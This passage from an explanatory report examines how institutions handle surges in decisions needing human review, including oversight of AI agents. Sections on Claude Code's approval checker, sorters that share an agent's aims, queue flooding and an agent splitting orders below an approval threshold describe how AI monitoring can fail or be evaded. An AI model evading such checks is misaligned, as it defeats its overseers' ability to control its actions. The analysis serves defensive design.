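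California's experience shows why new staff helped so little. Its Employment Development Department (EDD, 2020) told the governor that it had begun the year with enough staff for an unemployment rate of 3.9%. By April the rate was 16.2%. *Employment Development Department Strike Team Detailed Assessment and Recommendations* (Richardson and Pahlka, 2020) found that more than 20,000 claims a day were going to staff who had never processed more than 2,400 a day. Utilisation was therefore above 8, twice the level in the ten-reviewer example.

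An experienced processor could handle 24 claims a day, so around 830 of them working on nothing else might have kept up. *Overseeing Improvements at the Employment Development Department During COVID-19* (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2020) reports that the department hired more than 5,000 people. But the job had an 800-page training manual and took six months to learn. Experienced staff left their own cases to teach the new hires, sometimes in remote classes of 180. Recalculating a claimant's benefit took two to five times as long in July as in January, partly because of the move to remote work. The department had assigned 515 more people to those recalculations, but they had nothing to do because the waiting cases required years of experience. Richardson and Pahlka advised against overtime for new hires in their first three months because the extra hours only made more work for experienced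 colleagues.

The department also tried shorter training. It quadrupled its call-centre staff to 5,640, but the full course took nine months even after it was shortened, and agents needed about 90 days before they could answer even basic questions about filing a claim. So it trained a second group only in simple tasks such as resetting passwords, and some of them were answering calls within days. According to the California State Auditor's *EDD's Poor Planning and Ineffective Management Left It Unprepared to Assist Californians* (2021), these agents put 29% of the calls they answered on a list for someone else to return. Richardson and Pahlka estimated that they resolved at most 1.4% of calls in one August week. Callers who got no help rang again, which lengthened the queue. In late April the average caller had tried at least ten times.

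The people who could process claims spent their time on automated fraud flags instead. The software sent about 40% of online claims to staff, mostly to verify identity, and a mismatched middle initial was enough to trigger a flag. Of 183,167 such cases from May to July, reviewers judged 804 to be impostors, or 0.44%. Even that may be too high, because an appeals board overturned 53% of the identity decisions that claimants appealed. Fraudsters who had a victim's correct details often passed through the automatic route, which no person checked. Doubling the staff would have cleared the flags twice as fast but would not have caught those fraudsters.

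California's leaders also dropped some of the checks. In March they told the department to pay claimants before deciding whether they met key eligibility rules, and in April they told it to stop collecting claimants' regular statements that they still qualified. The California State Auditor warned that this removed a barrier to fraud, left the department with a large backlog of postponed checks, and meant that honest claimants might have to repay money. But waiting would have left people without income during a lockdown.

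Borrowing staff also weakened the checks on payment accuracy, a drawback that was easy to overlook. All six audited states moved the investigators who measured payment accuracy to claims processing, with federal approval, for the second quarter of 2020. They were the best reinforcements available because they already knew the rules, and they took over the work almost seamlessly. But the government then had less information about improper payments just as the risk of fraud was rising. The federal agency defended the move as common sense and said that other employees handled fraud prevention. An institution that plans to borrow its quality checkers in a crisis needs another way to measure its error rate, such as automated tests with planted errors.

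California eased the load largely by sending fewer claims to human reviewers. By November 2020 it was processing more than 90% of online claims automatically, although some of the measures behind that figure were temporary. FOX 11 Los Angeles' *More than 800K California EDD claims paid out more than 21 days* quotes the state employment department's claim that new identity software stopped over 357,000 fraudulent attempts between October and December. Nationally, first payments were still slow in June 2021, when 38% of people receiving one had waited more than three weeks, compared with about 7% in January 2020, NECN reported.

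### YouTube sends its reviewers home

In March 2020, the pandemic kept many of YouTube's trained reviewers from working. Software normally flags videos that may break the site's rules, and people judge most of the flags. Reviewers clear millions of flagged videos every quarter.

With far fewer reviewers, YouTube could either remove only the videos they had time to check or let its software remove more by itself. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) explains that it chose the second option and accepted that some harmless videos would be removed. Removals rose from 6.1 million in the first quarter to 11.4 million in the second, according to Tubefilter's *YouTube Took Down Most Videos Ever In A Single Quarter*. They more than tripled in categories such as violent extremism and child safety, where YouTube chose to accept lower accuracy.

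TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* reported that appeals rose from 166,000 to 325,000 and that YouTube restored 161,000 videos, about four times as many as in the previous quarter. The share of appeals that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%. That share doesn't measure how many removals were wrong, because fewer than 3% of removals were appealed and people with a good case are more likely to appeal. Restored videos made up 1.4% of all removals, up from about 0.7%. The true error rate was probably higher, since some people whose videos YouTube wrongly removed never appealed.

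YouTube had prepared for this by assigning extra people to appeals. It also stopped issuing strikes, its formal penalties against a channel, for videos that no person had reviewed, unless it was very confident that they broke the rules. Reviewing 325,000 appeals takes much less time than reviewing 11.4 million removals, and YouTube can restore a wrongly removed video. The same arrangement would be useless for a missile strike, which cannot be undone.

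By September, YouTube was planning to give people a larger role again because its software had removed too much, according to a Financial Times report summarised in the Taiwan FactCheck Center's *AI執法過當 YouTube擬重增人工審查比重* (2020). YouTube's product chief, Neal Mohan, still defended the software's speed. More than 70% of the videos removed that spring had fewer than ten views. Claire Wardle of the non-profit First Draft said software had become good at finding violence or pornography but struggled with material such as a rambling three-hour video about a conspiracy theory. YouTube sent returning reviewers where they could do the most good. These reviewers already knew its rules, so YouTube could use them much sooner than California could its new hires.

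### Is paying for idle reviewers a waste?

A standing team of 47 would be busy only 15% of the time in calm periods, and a finance department would question paying 37 of them to wait for a crisis that may not come.

Fire departments set staffing by how quickly an engine must arrive, and they accept that a crew may spend most of a shift without a fire. Firefighters use quiet hours for training, inspections and medical calls. Reserve reviewers could use quiet periods to recheck samples of approved proposals. Most American firefighters are volunteers with other jobs, which makes them closer to cross-trained staff than to a full-time reserve.

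Whether a reserve is worth its cost depends on how much harm a missed error does. If the eight-hour crisis happens once a year, the reserve would prevent about 43 of the 62 errors that ten hurried reviewers would miss. If its 37 members are each paid for 2,000 hours a year and do nothing else of value, each prevented error costs about 1,700 hours of pay, or most of one person's working year. That is far too much to pay to prevent an error over a $350 blood test, but very little to pay to prevent an airstrike on a school.

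If the institution instead cross-trains the 37 people, who keep their other jobs and practise reviewing for half a day each month, practice and the crisis itself take about 2,100 hours a year. Preventing each error then takes about 48 hours of staff time. This assumes that practice keeps their detection rate at 80% and that their usual work can wait for a day. The second assumption often fails because a crisis at a bank or a hospital tends to leave nobody with time to spare. Similarly, fire departments' agreements to lend engines to neighbours work well for a warehouse fire but badly when wildfires threaten a whole region.

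### How large a surge staffing can handle

Adding reviewers can preserve full review when the surge is a few times the normal load, the extra people already know the work, and other offices are not competing for them. Under those conditions, a large institution could arrange the 37 trained people needed for a day in the example. Hiring after a surge begins does not help if the surge lasts only hours. If it lasts months, new hires have time to become useful, provided the institution keeps enough experienced reviewers on cases while others train the new staff.

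Growth in AI proposals is harder to match. At 4,000 proposals an hour, the staffing rule requires 420 reviewers. Engineers could reach that volume of proposals in minutes by running more copies of an AI system, while California needed six months to train a claims processor. Naito shows that if the load keeps compounding every year, extra capacity only postpones the overload.

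## Choosing which decisions a person sees

An institution that can't add enough reviewers can still decide what its existing ones look at. Triage is a rule for that choice: some proposals get a full review, some a brief one and some none. The best rule spends each minute where it prevents the most loss:

loss prevented by one more minute = chance that the proposal is wrong × harm if it goes through × rise in the detection rate from that minute

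A decision with a 1% chance of a $100,000 mistake deserves attention before one with a 20% chance of a $1,000 mistake, because its expected loss is $1,000 rather than $200. The last factor, whether more review time would prevent the mistake, is easier to forget. Extra time doesn't help if reviewers, like Cigna's doctors, don't see the information that would reveal a mistake.

The gain also shrinks as a review goes on. In the ten-reviewer example, reviewers catch 24% of errors in the first minute and only another 6% in the sixth. But a high-risk proposal is 20 times as likely to be wrong as a low-risk one, so reviewers still catch about five times as many errors in the sixth minute on a high-risk proposal as in the first minute on a low-risk one.

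### How good the sorting has to be

In each hour of the crisis, the ten reviewers together have 600 minutes to review 400 proposals. The 40 high-risk proposals contain 8 errors and the other 360 contain 3.6. If the reviewers spend 90 seconds on each proposal, they catch 33% of the 11.6 errors, or 3.8.

Suppose instead that a sorting rule picks out all 40 high-risk proposals. Reviewers spend six minutes on each, which leaves time to give 60 others the same review. The 100 reviewed proposals contain 8.6 errors, and reviewers catch 80% of them, or 6.9. They miss 4.7 errors an hour instead of 7.8, including 3 in the 300 proposals that nobody looks at.

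No real rule would find every high-risk proposal. Let *f* be the share it finds. Assume that it raises no false alarms and that reviewers pick their remaining full reviews at random from everything else. The number of errors caught in an hour is then

0.8 × [8*f* + (100 − 40*f*)/(400 − 40*f*) × (11.6 − 8*f*)]

The first term in the brackets is the number of errors in the proposals that the rule finds, and the second is the number that reviewers come across at random in the rest. If *f* is 0.36, the rule finds about 14 high-risk proposals, which contain 2.9 errors. The other 86 reviews cover 22% of the remaining proposals and include 1.9 of the 8.7 errors there. Reviewers catch 80% of these 4.8 errors, or 3.8, so using the rule no longer has an advantage over spending 90 seconds on each proposal.

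| How the team spends its 600 minutes | Caught per hour | Missed per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Full reviews of 100 proposals chosen at random | 2.3 | 9.3 |
| 90 seconds on everything | 3.8 | 7.8 |
| Full reviews, with a rule that finds about 36% of high-risk proposals | 3.8 | 7.8 |
| Full reviews, with a rule that finds 70% | 5.4 | 6.2 |
| Full reviews, with a rule that finds all of them | 6.9 | 4.7 |
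| A rule that finds all, 11.5 minutes on each high-risk proposal and 23 seconds on each of the rest | 8.0 | 3.6 |

The top row shows that, on this curve, deep reviews without a good rule for choosing them do worse than a quick look at everything. The 36% threshold is harder to meet than it looks because it assumes no false alarms, and every false alarm uses up a full review. More generally, deep reviews match the quick look only if about 20 of the 40 high-risk proposals are among the 100 reviewed, twice as many as expected by chance.

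The answer also depends on how many errors a short review catches. If a 90-second review caught more than 59% of errors, briefly reviewing every decision would catch more errors than fully reviewing only those selected by a perfect rule. An institution can test this by planting errors and comparing how many its reviewers catch at each speed.

### Why sending more to reviewers can lower safety

In the example, sending every proposal to a person reduces the number of errors caught, even though it seems like the cautious choice. If only the 40 high-risk proposals go to the reviewers, each proposal gets 15 minutes and the team catches 7.9 errors an hour. If all 400 go and the team divides its time evenly, it catches 3.8 an hour, even before accounting for fatigue.

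In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, the independent researcher Emre Turan simulated how fatigue affects human review. The simulation used 125 actions that a coding agent might propose, most of them chosen because they are hard to judge. Turan labelled 83 as dangerous, meaning that they should either require a person's approval or never be allowed. Each action had a risk score from 0 to 100, and those at or above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer caught every dangerous action at first, but after a set number of reviews, its reliability fell by two percentage points with each further review until it reached 20%.

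| Reviews before the reviewer tires | Safest share of actions to send | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed when everything is sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than measuring it, and says the result follows directly from that curve. The simulated reviewer also never takes a break, and the actions are harder than those on a normal day. The percentages are therefore weak evidence about any real team. But in general, an extra proposal is worth sending only if it lets reviewers catch more errors than it makes them miss elsewhere.

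The table also suggests that triage cannot replace reviewer capacity. Choosing the best threshold lowers the miss rate by 13 to 17 percentage points. Having a reviewer who lasts for 50 reviews instead of 10 lowers it by 34 points, with the best threshold used in both cases.

Extra proposals weaken review, so someone who wants a bad one approved could deliberately increase the number of proposals. An institution should therefore not assume that every surge is an accident.

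### Software that decides when to ask a person

Computer scientists study this choice as "learning to defer", where "defer" means handing a case to a person. The simplest systems hand over whatever the AI is unsure about. Later ones also estimate whether the person would do better. Most of this research assumes a single expert who never tires and has unlimited time, which is unrealistic in a crisis.

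*Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints* (Alves, Leitão and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that reviewers have unlimited time. Its system, DeCCaF, is for teams that review possible bank fraud. One model estimates the chance that an application is fraudulent, and another estimates how likely each analyst is to judge it correctly. A solver then assigns a whole batch of cases to minimize the expected cost of errors without giving any analyst more cases than they can handle. If it assigned each case separately, the best analyst would get everything. Managers set the limits when they use the system, not when they train it, so they can match them to who is working that day.

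Alves and colleagues tested DeCCaF on synthetic bank applications with teams of nine simulated analysts. The cost of errors fell by 8.4% on average. In one of the middle scenarios, it fell from 4.0 per 100 cases under random assignment to 3.4. DeCCaF was clearly better than the alternatives in five of six scenarios but no better than random assignment in the sixth. These reductions are useful but much smaller than the gap between a calm day and a fourfold surge.

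*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) presents FALCON, a system that accounts for a reviewer's tiredness. It decides who should judge each case based on the case itself and how many cases the person has already judged in that session. Because each case leaves the person a little more tired for later ones, FALCON learns to send them the cases where they help most.

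Zhang and colleagues compared FALCON with four systems that ignore fatigue on a standard image-sorting task. They averaged accuracy over every possible division of work between the AI and the person. When the simulated person stayed sharp, FALCON beat the best rival by 0.8 percentage points. Under normal fatigue it led by 3.8 points, and under rapid fatigue, with the person's accuracy falling from above 90% to below 50% within 80 images, by 5.0. (These figures are for systems that had trained on the same fatigue pattern.)

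The people in these tests were simulated too. For one test, Zhang and colleagues used a real fatigue curve from a 1997 study of mammogram readers. The readers' recall, the share of cases they correctly picked out, fell from 78% to 66% over 100 readings in a row. FALCON still did best, but it assumes that every case is equally tiring and that people recover fully between sessions, and neither is likely on the third night of an emergency.

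Both systems give the AI any case that people have no time or energy to decide, so in a crisis it would decide more unfamiliar cases. Alves and colleagues reject a popular design for a related reason. In that design, engineers train the AI to specialise in the cases it will keep, at the expense of those it will hand over. If too few people are available, the AI has to decide cases it never learned to handle.

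### Sorting rules in coding agents

In *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns*, Huang and Zhou (2026) describe a common arrangement they call an approval gate. Fixed rules block some actions, other rules allow low-risk ones, and a person decides the rest. They suggest sorting actions by whether someone can undo them and how much damage they could do.

In Claude Code's auto mode, Anthropic uses a model to make most of the approval decisions a person would otherwise make. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading or searching files, go ahead unchecked. So do edits inside the project folder, because the user can inspect and reverse them later. A checking model reviews everything else in two stages. It first gives a quick yes or no, erring towards blocking, and then reasons at length about any action it flagged. If an action is blocked, the agent receives the reason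 and may try a safer approach. The system calls in a person only after three refusals in a row or 20 in a session.

The second stage makes the system less annoying but less safe. In Anthropic's tests, the fast filter alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped. Adding the second stage reduced false alarms to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

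A team with reviewers available might do better to send them everything the fast filter flags. If a filter with those error rates screened the 400 proposals in the example, it would flag about 11 of the 11.6 wrong ones, along with 33 sound ones. The ten reviewers could spend more than 13 minutes on each flagged proposal and would catch more than 10 errors an hour. That is more than in any row of the first table, because the filter picks out individual errors, not just the riskiest tenth of proposals. However, the 6.6% comes from only 52 cases of one kind, and a filter may do much worse in a crisis.

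A person can also make fewer decisions by approving a whole plan instead of each step. If the 400 proposals were the steps of 40 plans, the reviewer would have 15 minutes for each plan. The reviewer could also see how the steps fit together, which matters because actions that are safe one at a time can do damage in combination, as Huang and Zhou note. Claude Code's users seem to take plans more seriously than permission prompts, since they reject plans far more often.

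Even after a reviewer approves a plan, an agent may do things the plan did not mention. In most of the cases Anthropic examined where a checking model let a dangerous action through, the model had recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed change to the code, has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Approving a plan gives the same kind of broad permission, so someone or something still has to compare each step with the plan and send the reviewer any step that goes beyond it.

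### Rationing the analysis of software flaws in 2026

The US National Vulnerability Database, which lists security flaws in software, had to introduce triage publicly. Its analysts used to add details to every entry, such as a severity score and the products affected, which companies use to decide what to fix first. NIST (2026), the agency that runs the database, reported that submissions rose 263% between 2020 and 2025. Analysts completed nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but still could not clear a backlog dating from early 2024.

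On 15 April 2026, NIST stopped trying to analyse every software flaw on its list. According to SC Media, it now adds full details only for flaws that attackers are known to have used, flaws in software the federal government uses, and flaws in software classed as critical. It aims to finish the first group within one business day. All other flaws, including the backlog from before March, stay on the list with no date for analysis. NIST also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the submitter had supplied one. It admitted that the criteria might miss some high-impact flaws and invited users to request an analysis by email.

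By late July, the database had recorded 45,207 flaws for the year, nearly as many as in all of 2025, and Carrier Management (2026) attributed the rise to AI. Abdullahi reported in *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (2026) that the year's count had passed 100,000 by 18 November. AI was not the only cause. *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update* (2026) shows that the code-hosting site GitHub published 4,313 entries from January to April, up from 785 a year earlier, partly because it was assigning numbers to old flaws that had none.

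NIST's first priority group has stayed manageable because attacks have grown much more slowly than discoveries. The Next Web, citing the security company VulnCheck, reported that flaws known to have been exploited rose 10% in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while published flaws rose 45%. Attackers had used 14 of 1,061 flaws that researchers had found with AI. Help Net Security's *AI vulnerability discovery is pushing 2026 CVEs toward 66,000* (2026) also reported that only a small and steady share needed fast action. But a rule based on known attacks works only after somebody has been attacked. A similar rule for AI proposals would send reviewers the kinds of action that had already gone wrong.

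Severity scores are a poor way to choose what a person reviews if nobody has checked the entries. According to *AI slop is flooding the CVE pipeline with fake flaws* (Constantin, 2026), the security company JFrog examined 55 flaws reported from a single GitHub repository and found that AI had invented 54 of them. The invented flaws had still reached the official database, and one had the maximum severity score of 10.

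The volunteers and few paid developers behind curl, a free data-transfer tool with perhaps 30 billion installations, had far less capacity than NIST. In 2025, the share of security reports they received that proved real fell from above 15% to below 5% because of AI-written junk. The project's founder, Daniel Stenberg, tried asking reporters to declare whether they had used AI. According to LWN, this worked for three or four reports, and then people stopped admitting it. Reporters' severity ratings didn't help either, because they marked every report as critical. An AI system that rates the risk of its own proposals could have the opposite incentive, to rate the risk too low.

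At the end of January 2026, curl stopped paying rewards for reports. By April, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), junk was no longer a problem, but credible reports were arriving at about twice the 2025 rate. In May, Stenberg wrote in *The pressure* that the project was getting more than one report a day, and that these reports were typically long and detailed and took up almost all his working time. Triage could no longer help much, because filtering out junk saves little time when most reports deserve a careful look.

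So curl's maintainers announced in *curl summer of bliss* (2026) that they would accept no reports from 1 July until 3 August. Afterwards, they wrote in *What the bliss taught us* (2026) that the break had gone "fine". As of May, curl's latest high-severity flaw dated from October 2023, so a month's delay was unlikely to hurt anyone badly.

### When the sorting rule fails in the crisis

Engineers fit risk scores to past cases, mostly from calm periods, and a crisis brings cases unlike those. California's fraud flags failed this way in 2020. Nearly everyone they flagged was genuine, and they often missed fraudsters. In the ten-reviewer example, a triage rule that mistakenly sent all 100 full reviews to low-risk proposals would catch 0.8 errors an hour, far fewer than the 3.8 the team catches by spending 90 seconds on every proposal.

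In calm periods, the ten reviewers have time to check everything, so a bad rule does no harm and nobody has a reason to notice it. They could use those periods to compare the rule's ratings with what they find, but a good result would be weak evidence that the rule works in a crisis.

The sorter may also share the errors of the system it sorts. If both rely on the same outdated record, the sorter will rate the system's wrong proposal as safe. The Minab school would have looked like an ordinary military target to any sorter that relied on the targeting database. Suppose a shared mistake caused an otherwise perfect rule to miss half of the wrong high-risk proposals in the example. The reviewers would catch about 4.3 errors an hour instead of 6.9, and most of the benefit of sorting would be lost. A test of the sorter would not reveal this problem if the people who wrote the test's answers had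 relied on the same record.

A sorter built from the same model as the AI system it screens could share that system's aims as well as its errors, which would be worse. If the system aimed to get a harmful action past its reviewers, the sorter might have the same aim and rate the action as harmless. Anthropic lists a model with goals of its own among the reasons an agent might do something dangerous, though it wrote when it introduced auto mode that it did not see this in practice. Anthropic makes both the agent and the model that checks it. The checker reads only the user's messages and the agent's commands, so the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision, but this precaution would not help if both already had the same aim or blind spot.

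One safeguard is to review a random sample of the proposals that the rule rates as safe. The example already includes this, since the reviewers choose their other full reviews at random. Counting errors in the sample is a slow way to discover that the rule has failed. If the rule found only 36% of high-risk proposals, reviewers would catch about 1.5 errors an hour in the sample instead of 0.5, a difference that nobody could distinguish from chance in the first hour. Reviewers would notice the failure sooner if they also counted the high-risk proposals that the rule had rated as safe, whether or not those proposals were wrong. About six would turn up in the first hour's sample, compared with none if the rule were working. Reviewers would miss about one more error an hour with random reviews than with the best split of their time, which seems worth accepting to learn so quickly that the rule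 has stopped working.

Alves and colleagues suggest random assignment for another purpose, which is to compare analysts fairly. A good sorting system gives the hardest cases to the best analysts, who then appear to make more mistakes. Giving every analyst some random cases avoids this problem and provides fresh data for retraining the system.

Using a second, independent model as the sorter helps only if it makes different mistakes from the first. Two models that each find 60% of high-risk proposals would together find 84% if their misses were unrelated, but only 60% if they missed the same ones. Models from different developers may still make the same mistakes, because they may have learned from similar data and may read the same files. Giving the second model a separate source of information, such as a recent photograph of a building, probably matters more than who developed it. People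 and models can also miss the same things. In Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 testers, the testers refused 15% of the dangerous commands that auto mode blocked, but only 5% of those it let through.

The most dependable safeguard is a fixed list of actions that a person always reviews, regardless of risk score. The list can include any action that could kill someone, can't be reversed, or moves more than a set amount of money. These criteria depend on how much harm an action could do, and a crisis changes that less than it changes the chance of error. On the first day of a war, for example, a model's 99% confidence in a target may be worthless, but a missile strike is still irreversible. Where the law requires a person to consider every case, the list must include all of them.

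However, a fixed list can cover more proposals than the reviewers have time for. The ten reviewers can fully review 100 proposals an hour. If the list covers 40 of the 400, they have time left for random checks. In a war or a cyberattack, most proposals might be for irreversible actions, and a list that was short in calm periods could soon cover 200 an hour. If the reviewers rushed those, the list would guarantee that a person signed each proposal, but not that anyone had reviewed it properly. An institution should therefore estimate how many listed actions a crisis would produce, and decide in advance which of them can wait.

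## Making decisions wait until someone can review them

An institution that cannot add reviewers or safely skip more reviews can still defer proposals. A deferral rule makes proposals wait, limits how many may proceed, or refuses them until someone can review them. Reviewers who defer the excess can give every proposal they handle its full time, however large the surge. But deferral causes delays, which can kill people in an emergency.

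### Four kinds of deferral and their opposite

| Form | What happens when reviewers are busy | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Queue | The proposal waits its turn | The wait grows for as long as the surge lasts |
| Cap | Only a fixed number may enter review each hour | Somebody has to decide who gets the places |
| Holding action | A reversible step, such as freezing a payment, limits the damage until a reviewer is free | The step does harm of its own |
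| Automatic refusal | The system rejects the proposal if no reviewer can reach it in time | Sound proposals fail too |

In the earlier example, a queue alone left the ten reviewers with a backlog that took 80 hours to clear. If they fully review 100 of the 400 proposals that arrive each hour and the system refuses the rest, they miss only 0.6 errors an hour, but the system also refuses 291 sound proposals. If it instead lets the 300 unreviewed proposals go ahead, 9.3 errors an hour get through.

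Letting unreviewed proposals through is tempting because people complain within minutes about a refusal but not about an action that went ahead. An attacker who floods the queue can get a harmful proposal through if unreviewed proposals go ahead by default, or block everyone's legitimate work if the system refuses them. Blocked work is also serious, but the institution notices it at once.

### Comparing the wait with the time available

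*SARC* (Besanson, 2026), a framework for building checks into the software that runs AI agents, gives a rule for when a proposed action should wait for review and when it should be refused. For each type of action that needs a person's review, the institution declares a reversibility window, which is the time someone has to undo the action. It then uses a queueing formula to estimate how long a proposal will wait for a reviewer. If the expected wait is longer than the window, the institution must add reviewers, change which actions it sends to them, or block that type of action. If no reviewer can reach a proposal in time, the system refuses it. Besanson calls approval without a time limit "deferred autonomy" and points out that a check is useless under heavy load if it lapses when reviewers are busy.

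In Besanson's example, an AI agent places orders for a company, and any order of €50,000 or more needs a manager's approval within 10 minutes. Suppose, using invented staffing figures, that three managers each take six minutes per order on average, so together they can review 30 an hour.

| Orders an hour | Utilisation | Average wait if nothing is refused | Share refused under the ten-minute rule |
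|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.67 | 2.7 minutes | 3% |
| 25 | 0.83 | 8.4 minutes | 7% |
| 27 | 0.90 | 16.3 minutes | 9% |
| 60 | 2.00 | Grows without limit | 50% |

The last column assumes that the system refuses an order if no manager has started on it within ten minutes, and that the agent doesn't resubmit it. At 25 orders an hour, the company passes Besanson's test because the average wait is under ten minutes, but the system still refuses 7% of orders because no manager starts on them in time. At 60 an hour, the system refuses half the orders, and managers still spend six minutes on each of the others.

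At that rate, the system would hold almost every order for nearly ten minutes before a manager took it or the system refused it. It could do better by counting the orders already waiting. Together, the three managers finish an order every two minutes, so they cannot start on a new order within ten minutes if five others are ahead of it. If the system refuses that order immediately, the buyer has those ten minutes to find another way.

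Besanson's rule uses one number for both how long an action can be undone and how long it can be delayed. The system holds the purchase order before sending it, so there is nothing to undo, and the 600 seconds is how long the buyer can wait. For other actions the two times differ greatly. Nobody can undo a missile strike, so its reversibility window is zero, and the rule, read literally, would refuse every strike unless a reviewer was free immediately. Yet a strike on a factory can usually wait for days. For a proposal that has not taken effect, the institution should compare the wait for review with how long the action stays useful. The reversibility window matters for actions that start provisionally.

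The rule also applies only to orders above the threshold, so an agent could split a €60,000 order into two of €30,000 and no manager would see either. Besanson tested SARC only on simulated purchasing and says the results do not predict how it would perform in a real company.

### A cap for load that keeps growing

Refusals can get an institution through a bad day. If AI systems send more proposals every year, the institution will soon be refusing most of them on ordinary days. Naito shows why hiring only postpones this. The load on reviewers grows by a percentage each year, while the number of trained reviewers grows by a roughly fixed amount at best. If capacity stays constant, the number of years until overload is

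ln(*s*) / ln(1 + *g*)

where *s* is capacity divided by today's load and *g* is the load's annual growth. At 30% growth, doubling capacity buys 2.6 years, and doubling it again buys only another 2.6. Halving the growth rate to 15% stretches each of those periods to about five years.

Naito's proposal, Flow-by-Flow, therefore limits what enters review. The institution sets a weekly limit on review time, such as 100 hours, and carries unfinished work over to the next week. Short, simple submissions go straight into the queue. To identify them, software counts features such as pages, patent claims and references and compares the counts with those of a typical submission. The sorting uses these counts rather than a judgement of the content, because an AI's judgement could be wrong and a person's would use up limited review time.

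Anyone who submits something unusually heavy, or more than their allowance, must give up something that software cannot copy. Naito's example is time spent waiting in person at an office that checks identity. If the base wait is two hours, a submission that scores eight times the threshold would require sixteen. Naito offers this only as proof that such a system is possible and hopes somebody will find a less burdensome one.

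The cap guarantees that reviewers never work beyond their budget, even if the software misjudges how much work a submission needs, but the queue can still grow long. The backlog stays within bounds only if the work admitted fits the budget on average, and if demand keeps compounding, the share admitted has to fall towards zero. In the median run of Naito's simulation, after ten years, 82% of demand exceeded capacity with hiring alone, compared with 50% under the full design. After twenty years the figure was above 90% for both. The design delayed overload by a median of three years, and most of that advantage disappeared if people learned to game the scoring within about six years. These results depend on growth rates that Naito assumed. The most robust part of the design was also the simplest, a limit on how many items each verified person may submit.

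The cap is also harder on some people than others. A rich applicant can pay someone to wait, while a disabled applicant, or one who lives far from the office, may struggle to wait at all. People have a legal right to a court hearing within a reasonable time, so a cap that suits a journal may be unlawful in a court. Naito suggests fixing an applicant's legal date at filing, so that they keep their place despite the delay, and creating fast lanes for urgent types of case. Eligibility for a fast lane would depend on the formal type of proceeding, so nobody would have to assess each claim of urgency. Naito also responds that overloaded review is unfair too, since hurried reviewers rely on signals such as an applicant's reputation.

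Flow-by-Flow is meant for lasting growth in submissions where anyone may submit. A bank that runs its own AI agents can slow them down, and growth rates hardly matter in a surge that lasts eight hours. The cap on review time is still useful in such a surge, and so is tying allowances to verified people, because an allowance for each agent would do little to limit submissions if an engineer can start a thousand copies.

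### When trading halts caused trouble

Three past events show the downsides of deferring decisions. In each, institutions held back an automated service because they could not be sure it was safe to continue, though none of the events involved people approving AI proposals.

After the "flash crash" of May 2010, US stock exchanges adopted rules that pause trading in a security when its price moves outside a band around a recent reference price. On 24 August 2015, fears about China's economy set off heavy selling as the market opened. The Trade's *Market opening failures increased summer volatility* put the number of halts at 1,278. According to an estimate in Markets Media's *August volatility draws SEC scrutiny on ETFs*, about 85% of the day's halts were in exchange-traded funds, baskets of investments that trade like shares.

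The band worked well only when the reference price was accurate. If a security had no trade in the opening auction, the system used the midpoint between the first offers to buy and to sell, which can be far apart when traders are panicking. The exchanges' analysis, described in a document from the SEC, the US market regulator, showed that this often produced a skewed reference price, and that most of the halts hit securities with no opening trade. A price that was returning to normal could therefore trigger a halt. Compliance Week's *Exchanges join forces to harmonize trading halts* (2016) reported that the exchanges' inconsistent responses also made the day worse.

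Halts can also affect securities that are still trading. A fund is hard to value when trading has stopped in some of the shares it holds, and the regulator later commissioned a study of how the halts affected linked options and futures (SEC, 2017). ICI, the trade association for US investment funds, argued that the halts had worked and blamed flaws in the wider trading rules. In July 2016, the exchanges changed how they set the opening reference price.

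An institution that pauses AI proposals could make the same mistakes. A trigger that compares activity with a bad baseline will stop normal work, and pausing one system may leave others acting on incomplete information. A trading halt also normally ends on a timer, whether or not anyone has worked out why the price moved. If paused AI proposals resumed the same way, they would go ahead later without review.

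### Thirty flights an hour

On 28 August 2023, the software that processes flight plans for UK air traffic control received a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. Two points on the route, one in North Dakota and one in northern France, had the same three-letter code, and the software calculated that the plane would leave British airspace before entering it. According to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), the system shut itself down to avoid sending bad data to controllers. The backup ran the same software and also shut down. The whole sequence took about 20 seconds.

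Staff could still type in flight plans at seven terminals, but only about 60 an hour, compared with about 800 in a normal busy hour. NATS, the company that runs UK air traffic control, therefore limited flights to what its staff could safely handle. The first cap, at 11:00, was 360 flights an hour, or about three quarters of expected demand. The cap fell to 60 at about 12:30 and 30 at 13:00, because the flight data already in the system was becoming less reliable and staff had more and more updates to type in.

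Engineers restored automatic processing at about 14:30, and NATS had lifted all the limits by 18:03. NATS recorded no safety incidents, and about 75% of the day's planned flights operated. But cancellations left passengers waiting for replacement flights for the rest of the week. The Civil Aviation Authority's panel put the total cost at £75 million to £100 million and the number of people affected at more than 700,000, or about £107 to £143 per person.

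The cap could not apply to aircraft already in the air or to those departing from outside Europe and its neighbours. NATS staff also exempted individual flights when this was safe, particularly those that needed priority. A review queue will also contain some proposals that cannot be held back, and any cap has to leave room for them.

Hiring more staff would have been a poor alternative. NATS estimated that it would need about 200 more people, at £10.75 million a year, to process 80% of the normal volume by hand, and that so much typing would cause more errors. The 2023 failure cost as much as employing them for seven to nine years. The panel agreed that hiring them was not justified.

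The shutdown would have been a better trade-off if the repair had been faster. The faulty flight plan stayed at the front of the queue and shut the system down again each time engineers reconnected it. The manufacturer estimates that it found the solution within 30 minutes of NATS's call, but NATS did not call until more than four hours after the failure. A review queue needs a way to set aside an item that nobody can process, and staff need to know whom to call when the queue stops.

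### Websites that closed while they waited for a fix

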